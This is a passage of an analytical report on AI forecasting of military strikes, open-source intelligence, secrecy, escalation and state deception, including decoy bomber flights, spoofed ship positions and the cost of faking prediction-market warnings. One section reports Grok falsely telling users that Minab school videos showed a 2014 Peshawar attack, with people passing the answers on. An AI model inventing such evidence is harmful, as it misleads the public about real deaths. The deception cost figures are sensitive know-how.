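Considering base rates seems to help. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of studies by the forecasting site Metaculus, surveyed people who had built bots for a 2025 contest. Among the prizewinners, 40% of those in the top 15 calculated base rates explicitly, compared with 7% of those in the bottom half.

### Scores against people and markets

AI forecasters have caught up with the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. The best evidence comes from Metaculus, where professionals and bots answer the same questions before anyone knows the outcome. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The gap had been 20 points a year earlier. Adding more bots made the bot team worse, and a team of all 274 lost by 12 points.

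In September, Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported that an AI had won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. The Forecasting Research Institute had announced in July that several systems were statistically tied with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts dated from 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is fair, and the institute had listed the same caveat. The objection doesn't apply to the Metaculus results.

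Comparisons with market prices are more mixed. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, gave eight models 287 questions dated 1 July 2026 and let them search only for material published earlier. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared error of a forecast:

Brier score = average of (forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so someone who always answers 50% has a squared error of 0.25. The best model reduced that error by only about 31%. On the 54 questions that matched a Polymarket contract, however, six of the eight models were about as accurate as the market price. Without search, all eight did worse than the market.

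*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compares entries on ForecastBench, which shows forecasters a market price, with the market itself. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none demonstrably beat it. This was a demanding standard, because the entries were compared with the market price on the day forecasts were due, while the forecasters had seen the price from ten days earlier. But the benchmark's own test models would also have done better by submitting the earlier price they were shown. On a 100-point scale where always answering 50% scores 50, they scored 51.5 without seeing a price and 68.1 with one, while copying the price would have scored 70.9.

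A forecast that mostly follows the market price is another repeated signal. An analyst who sees a price of 60 cents and a model's forecast of 60% may have learned only the price. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, measured how much a model adds to an existing forecast from a market, a crowd or a statistical method. In its simplest form the combination is:

combined forecast = existing forecast + weight × (model's forecast − existing forecast)

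If a model's forecast gets a weight of 0.2, combining its forecast of 40% with an existing forecast of 20% gives 24%. The weight is estimated from past questions, and is positive if the outcomes tended to fall on the model's side when the two forecasts differed. Tiwari and colleagues used older, freely available models, the best of which had a 25% larger squared error than the existing forecasts. Combining the models with those forecasts still reduced the error by 3.35%. The models' contribution roughly halved when they saw the existing forecast before making their own, so it is better to get the model's forecast before showing it the existing one.

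These results do not prove that agents can foresee a secret attack, because many of the test questions concern events that nobody is trying to hide, such as economic statistics. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI equals the best humans on traditional questions but thinks researchers still need to learn how its performance declines on less traditional ones. Matching the market would not be enough either, since Polymarket's median price a day before a military strike was only 32 cents.

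In the test by Wang and colleagues, searching improved all eight models overall, but on geopolitical questions it helped little or made them less accurate. This may be because much of the coverage before a geopolitical event is commentary and competing predictions. Several models also gave more weight to a specific but unofficial report than to a newer official statement.

### What models predicted before the February 2026 strikes

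Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, gave models the news available on 27 February 2026, the day before the United States and Israel attacked Iran. The models' answers generally treated war as close but differed on the negotiations in Geneva. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described the build-up as having its own momentum and rated diplomacy as unlikely to prevail. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash gave more weight to reports of progress and suggested that Trump might be using the force as leverage. All the models had the same articles, so more articles of the same kind would probably not have resolved the disagreement.

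The experiment has two weaknesses as a test of warning. Li and colleagues chose the dates in hindsight because something important had happened, so they included no tense weeks that ended quietly. Later information also seems to have leaked into the experiment. One question dated 27 February is about the announcement of Operation Epic Fury, the name of the American campaign that began the next day. In an answer about events on 28 February, Claude discusses the appointment of a new Iranian supreme leader, which happened on 3 March according to the study's timeline.

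On 25 February, three days before the US-Israel strikes on Iran, The Jerusalem Post published an exercise in which it had repeatedly pressed four chatbots to name the day of a hypothetical American strike. Grok correctly chose 28 February. ChatGPT chose 3 March, Gemini 4–6 March, and Claude 7 or 8 March (Çıtak, 2026, *xAI's Grok accurately predicts Feb 28 US-Israel strikes on Iran*).

Together, the four answers covered seven of the 11 days from 26 February to 8 March, so an attack on a randomly chosen day in that period would have had a 64% chance of matching at least one of them. Grok named the same date in a later check, but this was not independent confirmation because the same system was answering from the same news. Grok had also tied its forecast to the outcome of the Geneva talks, which were public knowledge.

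### Systems that merge the data

ForecastBench and the Metaculus contests provide the most useful published records of forecasts made in advance. Both score answers to preset questions, whereas a warning system has to determine when to raise an alarm without being prompted. There is much less evidence about systems that merge news, tracking data, images and prices.

The American military's Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, is the best-known government example. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that it combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other sources into a single picture of the battlefield. Commanders used it in the war on Iran to identify targets and choose weapons. Predicting an attack is a different task, and Klare gives no error rate for either.

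Merging data also doesn't correct an old mistake in one of the sources. An American missile hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on the first day of the war, killing more than 170 people. A preliminary military assessment found that intelligence maps did not show that the site, once part of a military base, had become a school. Klare says it is unclear whether AI contributed to the strike.

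The public system *CausalAlpha* compares its daily counts of Telegram messages with the prices of oil, shares, bonds and currencies. It found only a weak connection between the messages and later price movements. The strongest link, between news of conflict and energy shares, appeared in 53% of repeated samples, and whether the news or the shares seemed to move first depended on the statistical threshold. These results are correlations in past data rather than scored forecasts.

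*Signal vs Noise*, by Riskline, which sells travel-risk alerts, gives figures for relevance instead of accuracy. Only 13% of the Iran-related messages the company collected in the month before the February strikes met its relevance threshold, compared with 59% once the war began. These are the company's own figures, but the pattern is plausible. It means useful reports were hardest to pick out before the strikes, when a warning would have mattered most.

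### Invented evidence and contaminated tests

Language models can also add false evidence. After the Minab strike, users who asked Grok where videos of the school had been filmed got the false answer that they showed a 2014 attack on a school in Peshawar, Pakistan. Factnameh's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation* reports that people often took Grok's wrong answers as confirmation and passed them on. Another program may then collect those posts and count them as new sources. Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, told AFP that models may invent things when used to judge how important a report is or what caused an event.

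Tests on past events can make models look better than they are. A warning system may seem to predict an attack that it already knows about. The model may have learned the outcome in training, and telling it to pretend otherwise doesn't work well. It can also find the outcome while searching, because an old news page may contain later updates. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues had another model check every web page without seeing the question or the answer. The checking model withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages because they contained later information or their timing was unclear.

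### Too few operations to learn from

Even a clean test needs enough operations to measure how signals overlap. The hypothetical example has 20 operations in 19 years. Three signals that can each be on or off make eight combinations, so there are only 2.5 operations per combination on average. A program trained on so few cases could easily learn the peculiarities of one crisis as if they were a general pattern.

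False alarms can supply some of the missing information without an analyst having to wait for an operation. In the example, the tanker signal gives about ten false alarms in four years. The betting price would jump in only one or two of those weeks if it were independent of the tankers, but in eight or nine if bettors were following them. If the price jumps in 85% of false tanker alarms, its extra likelihood ratio is at most 1 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.2, even if it also jumps before every operation. The chance of an operation would then be no more than 28%.

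## What the loss of secrecy does to surprise and escalation

Exposing an attacker's preparations doesn't always prevent the attack. Outsiders watched the Russian army gather around Ukraine in 2021–22 and an American force gather around Iran in early 2026, and both attacks went ahead. Researchers disagree about whether such exposure makes war less likely on average, and some argue that it makes crises more dangerous.

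### Strategic and tactical surprise

An attacker achieves strategic surprise if the enemy doesn't expect a war and so isn't ready for one. It achieves only tactical surprise if the enemy expects an attack but doesn't know the hour, place or method. *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021* (Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner, 2024) concludes that Russia achieved some tactical surprise in February 2022 but no strategic surprise.

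American officials thought Russia would probably invade Ukraine on 20 January 2022, and President Biden told allies that the invasion could come on 16 February. Both dates were wrong. On 18 February Biden warned that Russia would invade within the week, and The Intercept (2022) noted that this proved accurate. The warning from Estonia's foreign intelligence service was arguably more useful than any date. The service judged that the Russian army would be ready from the second half of February, and that only a political decision would then remain.

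That decision can come very late. In a study of warning intelligence that Gustafson and colleagues quote, Cynthia Grabo wrote that troops in position usually need their orders no more than a few hours ahead. The raid on Caracas fits this pattern well.

Some governments saw the Russian build-up and still didn't expect an invasion. The CIA and MI6 sent Kyiv memos about their alarming assessments in October 2021, according to NDTV, but Ukraine's leaders and French military intelligence believed until the last moment that Russia was bluffing or would not dare. The French correctly expected that trying to conquer Ukraine would bring Russia heavy losses, which American officials privately put at 300,000 casualties by August 2023, but they wrongly assumed that Vladimir Putin would not accept them.

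The United States and Israel similarly had little chance of strategic surprise against Iran in February 2026, because the force had been gathering in public for weeks. The public did not know the hour of the attack, and betting prices had not indicated it. The killing of Ali Khamenei on the first day suggests that Iran didn't know the hour either, though Iran's intelligence is not public. The scale or direction of an attack can also surprise people who expect one. CSIS had thought an American attack on Iran's leaders unlikely, and Ukraine misjudged the directions from which Russia would invade.

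The preparations for D-Day probably could not be hidden today, an argument that the political scientists Theo Milonopoulos and Erik Lin-Greenberg repeat in Good Authority. But Germany already expected an invasion of France in 1944. It didn't know exactly where or when, and satellite pictures of crowded English ports would not have settled either question.

### Whether being seen deters an attacker

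*Spying from Space* (Early and Gartzke, 2021) makes the best statistical case that visibility prevents war. It examined pairs of states from 1950 to 2010 and found that military disputes with heavy casualties were significantly less likely if either state had reconnaissance satellites, and especially if both did. The proposed explanation is that an attacker who can't achieve surprise needs a larger and more expensive force to win, so some attacks stop being worthwhile.

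The study controlled for power, alliances and distance, but few states had such satellites, and several of those also had nuclear weapons, so it is hard to be sure that the satellites explain the result. Most of the study period also came before anyone could buy sharp commercial images. In a limited test of commercial imagery, the result was in the same direction, but the test covered only about a decade.

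In January 2022 Gartzke and Early applied the argument to Ukraine in Good Authority. They suggested that Putin might hesitate because an invasion without surprise would have to be so large. After he invaded, they wrote in 360info that satellites are like security cameras, which deter some criminals and only film others. This is a fair defence of a claim about averages, but it also means that a government watching a particular build-up can't count on visibility to stop it.

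Gartzke and Early also point out that Russia openly used the possibility of an invasion to press demands on NATO, which led many observers to suspect a bluff. A visible military buildup can serve as a threat as well as a preparation for war, so a state that wants concessions may have little reason to hide it.

The visibility of Russia's preparations did more to help Ukraine's defence than to prevent the attack. Western governments used the months of warning to equip and train Ukrainian forces, and published evidence helped to build support for sanctions. But open signals provided only part of the warning. According to Gustafson and colleagues, American intelligence had penetrated Russia's political and military leadership, and secret sources shaped the assessments as much as public ones did.

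Washington and London also tried to expose false pretexts before Russia could use them. Biden warned that Putin might falsely claim that Ukrainian forces had attacked civilians in the Donbas region. People who expect a staged incident are less likely to believe it. *Secret Intelligence and Public Diplomacy in the Ukraine War* (Dylan and Maguire, 2022) describes this early and very public use of intelligence as a remarkable development of an old practice.

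Its weakness was that the public had to trust the governments concerned, and many people remembered the false claims about Iraqi weapons in 2002 and 2003. Most of the American and British statements revealed little of the underlying evidence. The exception was satellite pictures, which outsiders could use to confirm that the troops were there, though not that Russia planned to fake an attack. The warnings didn't stop the invasion, and nobody can observe how other countries would have reacted without them.

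### What a rival can't see from space

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states fight at all when war costs both of them something. Some peaceful deal should leave both better off. Suppose that states A and B dispute a territory, and measure everything as a percentage of its value:

lowest share A will accept = A's chance of winning − A's cost of war

highest share B will concede = A's chance of winning + B's cost of war

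If states A and B dispute something worth 100, A has a 60% chance of winning a war over it, and each would lose 10 by fighting, both prefer any deal that gives A between 50 and 70 to war. But A may have secret weapons or plans and think its chance is 80%, while B thinks A's chance is only 40%. A will then demand at least 70 and B will concede at most 50, so no deal is acceptable to both.

On this account, public information about A's forces could prevent a war by bringing the two estimates together. But a state may lose its advantage by revealing it. Fearon notes that states may conceal their capabilities to protect the chance of a successful first strike. Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, its chief of staff put the odds of winning at fifty-fifty if the attack began immediately. Most European observers expected Russia to win easily, but Japan could hardly have corrected them by publishing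 its plans without giving up surprise.

Satellites are also much better at showing a state's forces than its willingness to fight. In Fearon's model, two states can agree completely about their relative strength and still go to war because one underestimates how much the other is prepared to suffer. French intelligence made this kind of error about Russia, despite having a clear picture of the build-up.

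A state can't solve the problem by stating its intentions, because a bluffing state would say the same thing. In July 1914 Russia told Germany that it would not tolerate Austrian military action against Serbia, but Germany's foreign secretary had already written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Mobilising troops is more convincing because it is expensive and hard to reverse, but for the same reasons it can make war more likely.

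*War Is in the Error Term* (Gartzke 1999) builds on Fearon's work to argue that researchers may become good at predicting crises but should expect to do little better than chance at predicting which ones will become wars. If states fight because they are uncertain about each other, anything that reliably distinguished the crises that end in war would also let the states bargain and avoid it.

Gartzke's argument is strongest while both sides are still bargaining. Once a leader has decided to attack, a spy can discover the decision, and American intelligence correctly forecast the invasion of Ukraine. But the argument still gives good reason to doubt that software will find a reliable sign of war in public data weeks ahead. If it did, the states involved could see the sign too and might change their behaviour.

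### When visibility rewards striking first

In the same model, surprise can make peace harder to keep. Suppose attacking first raises a state's chance of winning by 5 percentage points. A will now accept no less than 55, because it could attack first and win 65% of the time. B will concede no more than 65, so the range of possible deals shrinks from 20 points to 10. If the advantage exceeds 10 points, no deal is left that both states prefer to attacking first.

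Whether open signals help therefore depends on how they affect the attacker's advantage. They reduce it if they warn the defender in time to disperse its aircraft, but increase it if they reveal where those aircraft are parked, and one satellite picture can do both. According to Gartzke's summary, Fearon thinks an advantage to the attacker usually narrows the range of deals without eliminating it.

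Nuclear weapons are the most serious case. Igor Morić, a researcher at Princeton University, told Scientific American that satellites can calm a crisis by easing fears of an imminent attack. But he warned that if the United States always knew where China's mobile missile launchers were, China might doubt its ability to retaliate. It would then have a reason to use its missiles before losing them.

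Commercial images are not yet good enough to create that danger by themselves. Even with Vantor's most frequent coverage, the average wait for a picture would be about an hour. A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour could be 40 kilometres away by then. The greater risk would come from a government that combined such pictures with data from its own secret satellites, and from a rival that overestimated how well the combination worked.

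Transparency can also endanger weak states that have no nuclear weapons. Aftergood (2006), in *The Limits of Transparency*, summarises the political scientist Kristin Lord's argument that visible weakness can encourage a strong state to attack. A state with poor defences may therefore be safer if nobody can see them. Early and Gartzke's results suggest that, on average, satellites did more to deter attacks than to encourage them, but the pictures may still have helped an attacker in individual cases.

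Visibility also endangers troops. Sam Lazarus argued for the Council on Foreign Relations that Americans could die if well-timed bets tip off the targets of an operation. This is plausible, but the betting price before the Caracas raid was too low to give Maduro much warning.

The danger from images is better established, as Iran's use of a Chinese-built satellite showed. Public reporting on Planet's and Vantor's images in the Iran war has mostly concerned pictures taken after strikes, according to the Lieber Institute's *From Imagery to Targeting* (2026), but an attacker can use post-strike pictures too.

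Whether this is a drawback of visibility depends partly on whose troops are at risk. CNAS's *Boots on the Ground, Eyes in the Sky* (2022) recounts that days after Russia invaded, a Ukrainian minister publicly asked satellite companies for sharp, real-time pictures to help Ukraine fight back. The same picture can illustrate a human rights report or help aim a missile. Lawfare warns that armies may therefore treat commercial satellites as military targets, which could extend a war into space.

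### Secrecy that keeps wars small

The political scientist Austin Carson makes a different case for secrecy: it can help rivals avoid a larger war. Carson's main example is the Korean War. American intelligence knew that Soviet pilots were fighting American ones, and the CIA reported that as many as 30,000 Russians were physically involved. Both governments kept quiet about it. Winter-Levy (2019), in *Keeping the Adversary’s Secrets Secret*, explains the two parts of Carson's argument:

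- **Pressure at home.** If the public doesn't know about an attack by a rival, hawkish politicians and voters can't demand revenge for it.
- **A message to the rival.** A state that hides its own role, or stays silent about the other side's, shows that it wants to keep the war limited.

Carson borrows the sociologist Erving Goffman's comparison of social life to a theatre. The two governments can see backstage, while their publics see only the performance. In a 2019 interview with *E-International Relations*, Carson argued that a government that exposes a rival gives up some control of the conflict, because it invites pressure at home and suggests that it doesn't care about keeping the war limited. He acknowledged that keeping quiet has a drawback, because a state that expects its rival's silence may be more willing to intervene in the first place.

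In H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (2020), John Schuessler credits Carson's theory with explaining 12 of the 16 interventions Carson studied. But he thinks it works because the great powers could accept losing those wars. It would not apply to a war between the United States and China over Taiwan, where the stakes would be much higher. Dan Reiter adds that only a fairly small intervention can stay secret. China could not have driven American forces back in Korea in 1950 without sending an army too large to hide.

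Open signals make Carson's kind of secrecy harder to maintain. In 2021 researchers used commercial satellite images to find more than 100 suspected missile silos under construction in China. Milonopoulos and Lin-Greenberg suggest that Washington probably already knew about the silos and may have kept quiet partly to avoid pressure for a more confrontational policy. After the images became public, US Strategic Command all but confirmed the finding. They conclude that commercial satellites have left states less room to act out of public view.

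*Private Eyes in the Sky* (Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos 2021) used survey experiments to test part of Carson's argument. It found that commercial images can change people's opinions, and can strengthen or weaken the effect of government statements. So the images don't always push the public towards confrontation. The experiments measured public opinion, but Carson's argument depends on whether leaders then escalate. The silo discovery did not lead to a military clash.

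Publicity may not remove every benefit of secrecy either. Carson points to "open secrets", such as American support for Afghan rebels under Ronald Reagan, which the press covered widely. A government that refuses to acknowledge an operation can still signal restraint to its rival, even if it can no longer hide the operation from its own hawks. Satellite pictures therefore weaken Carson's argument about hiding operations from hawks more than his argument about signalling restraint.

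The recent American operations are a poor test of this theory. Carson excludes isolated raids that don't involve other major powers, and Washington publicly acknowledged both the capture of Maduro and the strikes on Iran. It had kept them secret beforehand only to protect the missions.

### How a false alarm could become a crisis

More information can also give people more to misread. The Wilson Quarterly's *Too Much Information* summarises a 1999 study by Bernard Finel and Kristin Lord of seven crises in which neither side wanted war. Four ended in war, and openness often made the crisis worse. In 1967 the Egyptian president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, could follow Israel's noisy domestic debate and find support in it for whatever he already believed. He assumed he could safely prolong the crisis, and war followed in June.

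Seven crises are a small sample, and it leaves out disputes that never became crises because each side could see that the other wasn't preparing to fight. Still, the Egyptian example shows that many accurate reports can support a false conclusion. Automated alerts could cause a similar error much faster.

Suppose that two hypothetical states, North and South, are in a tense dispute, but neither intends to attack:

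1. **The price jumps.** A gambler with no inside knowledge opens a new account and bets heavily that North will strike South this week. Bots copy the bet, and the price rises from 8 to 30 cents. Prices can certainly rise without an attack, as they did before the January 2026 deadline for a strike on Iran.
2. **Software raises an alarm.** South's program combines the price with tanker flights for a routine exercise and reports that an attack is likely. Commercial tools already send alerts about suspicious bets, and public dashboards show betting prices beside flight tracks. Whether any military warning system uses such prices is not publicly known.
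3. **South prepares.** Its commanders disperse aircraft and move missile launchers out of their bases. There is no public case of a state doing this because of a betting price. Minter argues that a large bet could influence an adversary even if it is wrong, and a lawyer quoted by The Cipher Brief imagines a bet on a power failure drawing defenders away from the real target. Both are arguments about what could happen.
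4. **North responds.** Its satellites show launchers leaving their bases, so it puts bombers on alert. History offers some support for this step, though not from cases that began with open signals. In 1914 mobilisations made it harder for each side to back down. In April 2021 Russia presented a "surprise check" of its forces as a response to NATO, but that may have been only an excuse.
5. **The alarm seems to come true.** Bettors notice the bombers and the price rises to 60 cents. South's program treats both changes as new evidence of an attack. No documented crisis has followed this loop.

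Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, provide a theoretical basis for the fourth step with a model of two sides that can't observe each other's actions perfectly and don't know each other's intentions. One side may mistake a harmless action for a hostile one and retaliate, and the other may then take the retaliation as proof of hostility. The model shows that such a spiral is logically possible, but it can't show how often a false alarm would start one.

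The fifth step is particularly dangerous because the new signals are real. An analyst who checks the satellite pictures will see that North's bombers are on alert. But North put them on alert in response to South's precautions, so the alert is much weaker evidence of North's original intentions than it would have been a week earlier. A program trained on data from ordinary weeks would miss this unless it also had data on what its own side had just done.

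The sequence also suggests that precautions may be riskier than they seem. Moving aircraft out of range may be sensible even if only one warning in four is right, but North might see it as preparation for an attack. Opening shelters or calling staff back from leave would look less threatening than moving missile launchers. A direct call between the two governments could also help, although Fearon's argument suggests that neither would fully believe the other.

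A rough calculation with invented probabilities shows why automation matters. The hypothetical alarm described earlier gives a false warning about two and a half times a year. If South takes visible precautions after one false alarm in ten, and North reacts to one in ten of those precautions, they will have such an exchange about once in 40 years. If South watches 100 streams with the same error rate, and both sides respond at the same rates, it will happen two or three times a year. A military that watches more data therefore needs stricter rules about which alarms justify moving its forces.

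### The case for exposing covert action

Secrecy also does harm that arguments about rival states tend to leave out, because governments use it against their own voters and legislatures. Schuessler studies leaders who use secrecy and deception to get around a public that doesn't want war. Carson replies that secrecy hides some acts from people who would demand peace and others from people who would demand revenge. An outsider usually can't tell which purpose a particular secret serves. A government could defend almost any secret operation, such as the US bombing of Cambodia and Laos during the Vietnam War, as an effort to prevent escalation.

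Independent evidence makes false denials harder to sustain. In 2014 commercial images of Russian bases contradicted the Kremlin's denials of involvement in Crimea, according to Gartzke and Early. Satellite images later showed bodies in Bucha, a Ukrainian town that Russian forces had occupied. When an American missile hit the primary school in Minab, the New York Times used satellite images to confirm what had happened. Without them, the public might have had to choose between the accounts of two governments with reasons to mislead, as Scientific American notes.

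Most of this evidence came after the event, so using it to hold a government responsible didn't require revealing the time of an attack beforehand. A legislature that wants to prevent a war needs to know earlier, but it can debate a visible build-up, such as the one around Iran, without knowing the date of a strike. A short secret raid is harder to oversee this way, because revealing that it is planned may be enough to make it fail.

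Jessica Weeks, another contributor to the roundtable, argues that voters who learn of a covert intervention may feel that their leader has evaded democratic checks, even if they support its aims. Closed briefings to a legislative committee are the usual compromise between secrecy and oversight. Carson notes that they can also reassure hawkish members that the president is doing more than the public can see. But the committee depends heavily on what the executive chooses to tell it. Its members, and journalists, can use commercial images and flight records to check some of those claims.

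A government can still refuse to admit an operation after it is exposed, and admitting it has legal consequences. Winter-Levy cites the legal scholar Alexandra Perina's argument that acts a state refuses to acknowledge can't serve as evidence of state practice, from which customary international law partly develops. A photograph may prove that an operation took place without the government ever having to defend it as lawful.

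## How states hide movements and plant false signals

A state that knows outsiders are watching can hide the traces of an operation or create false ones. The United States did both in June 2025, when a few bombers flew west in view of flight trackers while the bombers that struck Iran flew east unseen.

### What concealment costs

The simplest way to hide a movement is to stop transmitting. The B-2s that struck Iran sent none of the signals that Flightradar24 can receive. But airliners' collision-warning systems depend on other aircraft's transponders, so a silent aircraft can endanger nearby traffic. Limiting radio calls also makes coordination harder. In Iran Watch's transcript of the Pentagon briefing, *Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2025), General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the bombers met their escorts in a "complex, tightly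 timed maneuver" in a narrow piece of airspace.

An aircraft crossing busy civilian airspace can transmit a false identity. *Mystery Flight From Rome to Tehran* (Cenciotti, 2026) describes a business jet that made the trip on 3 November 2026 and stayed in Tehran for about eight hours. Its transponder code came from Italy's block and its call sign resembled an Italian registration, but neither matched any known aircraft. The false identity hid the operator but not the route, and it probably attracted attention because nobody had seen it before.

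Ground crews can work between satellite passes because orbits are predictable. Even at Vantor's best rate of 15 visits a day, crews would have about 96 minutes between pictures. Six hours of loading would take at least four sessions, and crews would have to cover everything again after each one. Other companies' satellites shorten the gaps further.

Telling fewer people about an operation leaves fewer who could leak it or bet on it. If each person independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking, a secret shared by 1,000 people would get out 63% of the time, and one shared by 100 about 10% of the time. Caine said very few people in Washington knew the timing or nature of the June strike. American forces in the Middle East, the most likely targets of retaliation, got no advance warning, although commanders had already strengthened their protection because of the general danger. Pete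 Hegseth said the administration notified Congress once the aircraft were safely out, but PBS News (2025) reported that some Republicans said they had received brief advance notice. It was unclear whether Washington had told Lebanon, Syria and Iraq, whose airspace the bombers crossed.

Telling people later leaves less time for a leak, but also less time to rehearse or to notice a mistake in the plan. Some time for a leak always remains. The bombers needed about 18 hours to reach Iran, so a ground worker who learned of the mission at take-off would still have had that long to use the information. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective found that eight Polymarket wallets made $1.8 million from the strike despite the secrecy.

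A state can also keep its forces at high readiness so that real preparations look routine. In the earlier hypothetical example, tanker flights set off an alarm in 80% of weeks before an operation and 5% of other weeks. If the state flew tankers so often that the alarm sounded in 40% of other weeks, the likelihood ratio would fall from 16 to 2, and the chance of an operation after an alarm would fall from 25% to 4%. But the state would have to fly the extra tankers in eight times as many of those other weeks, which would cost money and wear out aircraft and crews. Its rivals might also stay on alert, which would make surprise harder.

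### The decoy bombers of June 2025

American planners worried that Donald Trump's public comments would give Iran too much warning, so they devised a decoy, according to The Daily Beast's *How Trump Almost Sabotaged His Own Secret Iran Strike* (2025), which relays New York Times reporting. The Independent's *How Trump unleashed devastating 'Midnight Hammer' stealth strike on Iran* reports that Trump decided on Wednesday 18 June to use bunker-busting bombs. An official told the newspaper that the "two weeks" in the next day's White House statement was deliberate.

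Trackers already had reasons to expect bombers to move. Whiteman, the B-2s' base in Missouri, had closed for airfield maintenance but reopened on 19 June, four days early. Transport aircraft then began to arrive. On 20 June a public notice to pilots reserved airspace near Hawaii for refuelling the next day. TWZ reported these details in *B-2 Bombers Head West Across Pacific Amidst Iran Crisis* (2025), written while the decoys were in the air.

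The bombers took off at about midnight. Those flying west refuelled from the eight tankers that trackers were following, and met more tankers off California. Hobbyists listening to air traffic control heard the call signs Mytee 11 and Mytee 21 and concluded that two groups, with at least six B-2s in all, were crossing the Pacific.

By Saturday afternoon the story had reached the major news organisations. Fortune (2025) relayed a New York Times report that cited the trackers' posts and air traffic recordings. Unnamed officials told several outlets that the bombers were going to Guam, and told the Wall Street Journal there was no order to strike Iran. *US bombing of Iran started with a fake-out* (The Fiji Times, 2025) reported that experts thought the flight might be positioning the bombers for a later attack. The first bombs fell about five hours after TWZ recorded the officials' statements.

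The western decoy group may have contained only two B-2s, but it had enough tankers for a much larger force, according to TWZ's *B-2 Used As Decoy For Iran Strike Mission Is Stuck In Hawaii*. It drew attention away from the seven B-2s flying east and made the attack seem further off than it was.

Some evidence of the real mission was also public. That night a resident of Warsaw, Missouri, posted that nine B-2s had flown over, "headed due east". Hunterbrook, a news company with an investment affiliate, reported both this post and the westward flight at about 1 a.m. A reader that night had little reason to prefer one unverified post to tanker tracks, radio recordings, a notice to pilots and, later, officials' statements, which seemed to confirm one another but all reflected the same staged flight. The officials may have believed what they said, since Caine said only an extremely small number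 of people knew about the deception. Hunterbrook was too generous when it later called the episode a perfect example of the value of open-source intelligence.

Photographs published that day also showed 12 American tankers in the Azores, close to the real route. But many American aircraft stop there on the way to Europe, and the United States was openly sending forces to the Middle East.

It is less clear whether the decoy fooled Iran. Caine said that Iranian fighters did not take off and that he knew of no shots at the bombers. But B-2s are hard to detect, Israel had already badly damaged Iran's air defences, and American fighters flew ahead of the bombers to draw out any resistance. Any of these could explain why Iran didn't respond. The decoy also left the United States with one fewer usable B-2 out of 19, because one of the decoy bombers made an emergency landing in Honolulu and was stranded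 there.

### Fake equipment, ship positions and pictures

Most deception is much cheaper. In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, Maurin (2026) recalls making a fake radio call from a command post in Pokrovsk, Ukraine, in January 2025, because the people there knew Russian forces were listening. Russia and Ukraine have both used inflatable and wooden tanks, and Russia has painted exact silhouettes of its bombers on runways, according to Scientific American.

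Recognition software may label a painted outline as an aircraft. If a base has ten real bombers and ten painted ones, and the software identifies 95% of the real ones and half of the painted ones as bombers, it will count 14.5 bombers on average, about a third of them paintings. Raising the confidence required for a label would remove some paintings from the count, but probably some real bombers too.

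A painted decoy casts no shadow and never moves, so pictures taken at different times of day should expose it. An inflatable tank is harder to identify because it has height and soldiers can move it overnight. There is little public evidence of how well military recognition software distinguishes such decoys from real equipment, and Scientific American gives no error rates. High accuracy on ordinary pictures would not show that the software can do this, so a proper test has to include decoys.

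Ships can fake their GPS position so that AIS shows them somewhere else. This attracts less suspicion than turning AIS off, but satellites can help detect it. HawkEye 360, an American company, has 30 satellites that locate radio transmissions, including ships' radar, and can revisit most places about once an hour. If a ship's radar signal comes from a different place than its AIS position, the AIS position is probably false. False positions also create a danger at sea, because other crews use AIS to avoid collisions.

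A state can use AI to alter a real satellite image or generate a fake one. Another company's image of the same place would usually expose the forgery, but if its satellite passes only once a day, that could take until the next day. A fake image of an imminent attack may only need to convince people for a few hours.

### The price of a false warning

A state could fake a warning on a prediction market by buying "Yes" contracts on an attack that nobody was planning. The cost depends on the order book, which lists the offers that traders are waiting for someone to accept. The buyer has to take every offer below the target price:

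cost = sum of (price × contracts on offer) at each price below the target

Complete order books for Polymarket in 2024 and 2025 are not public, so *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) uses 173.7 million trades to estimate the cost of moving a price. It measures how far prices usually moved for each dollar of net buying. Net buying had a detectable effect in 43% of the contracts examined. Among those, the median cost of a five-point move was $21,773, and in the most prominent fifth of markets it was $56,927.

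Pushing a prominent contract from 8 to 30 cents, as in the earlier hypothetical crisis, would cost about $250,000 if the price rises in proportion to the money spent. A heavily traded contract on a war would probably need more. The bets placed in the hours before the February 2026 strikes on Iran came to about $855,000, so imitating a real surge might cost roughly that much. Either sum is less than 3 percent of the $36.6 million that Iran's Revolutionary Guard agreed to pay for a satellite. Whoever bought the contracts could also recover some of the money by reselling them.

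News coverage would make a false price more effective. Ibrahim and Zaki found that journalists cited a market's odds about a third more often after a sharp price move. But journalists cited only 1.4% of such moves within a week, and 6.9% in the most prominent markets. Dividing the cost of a move by its chance of being cited gives roughly $0.7–1.0 million per cited move, in both obscure and prominent markets. This ratio doesn't show that anyone could buy coverage for that amount, because the same news may have caused both the move and the citation.

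Hiding a real warning would be more expensive. Suppose insiders spend $100,000 on "Yes" contracts at 7 cents each, and the attacking state keeps the price down by selling them as many as they want. When the attack comes, the state must pay $1 on each of about 1.43 million contracts, a net loss of about $1.33 million to people who traded on its secret. The state would spend less by causing false surges in quiet weeks until observers stopped trusting surges.

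### Whether other traders correct a false price

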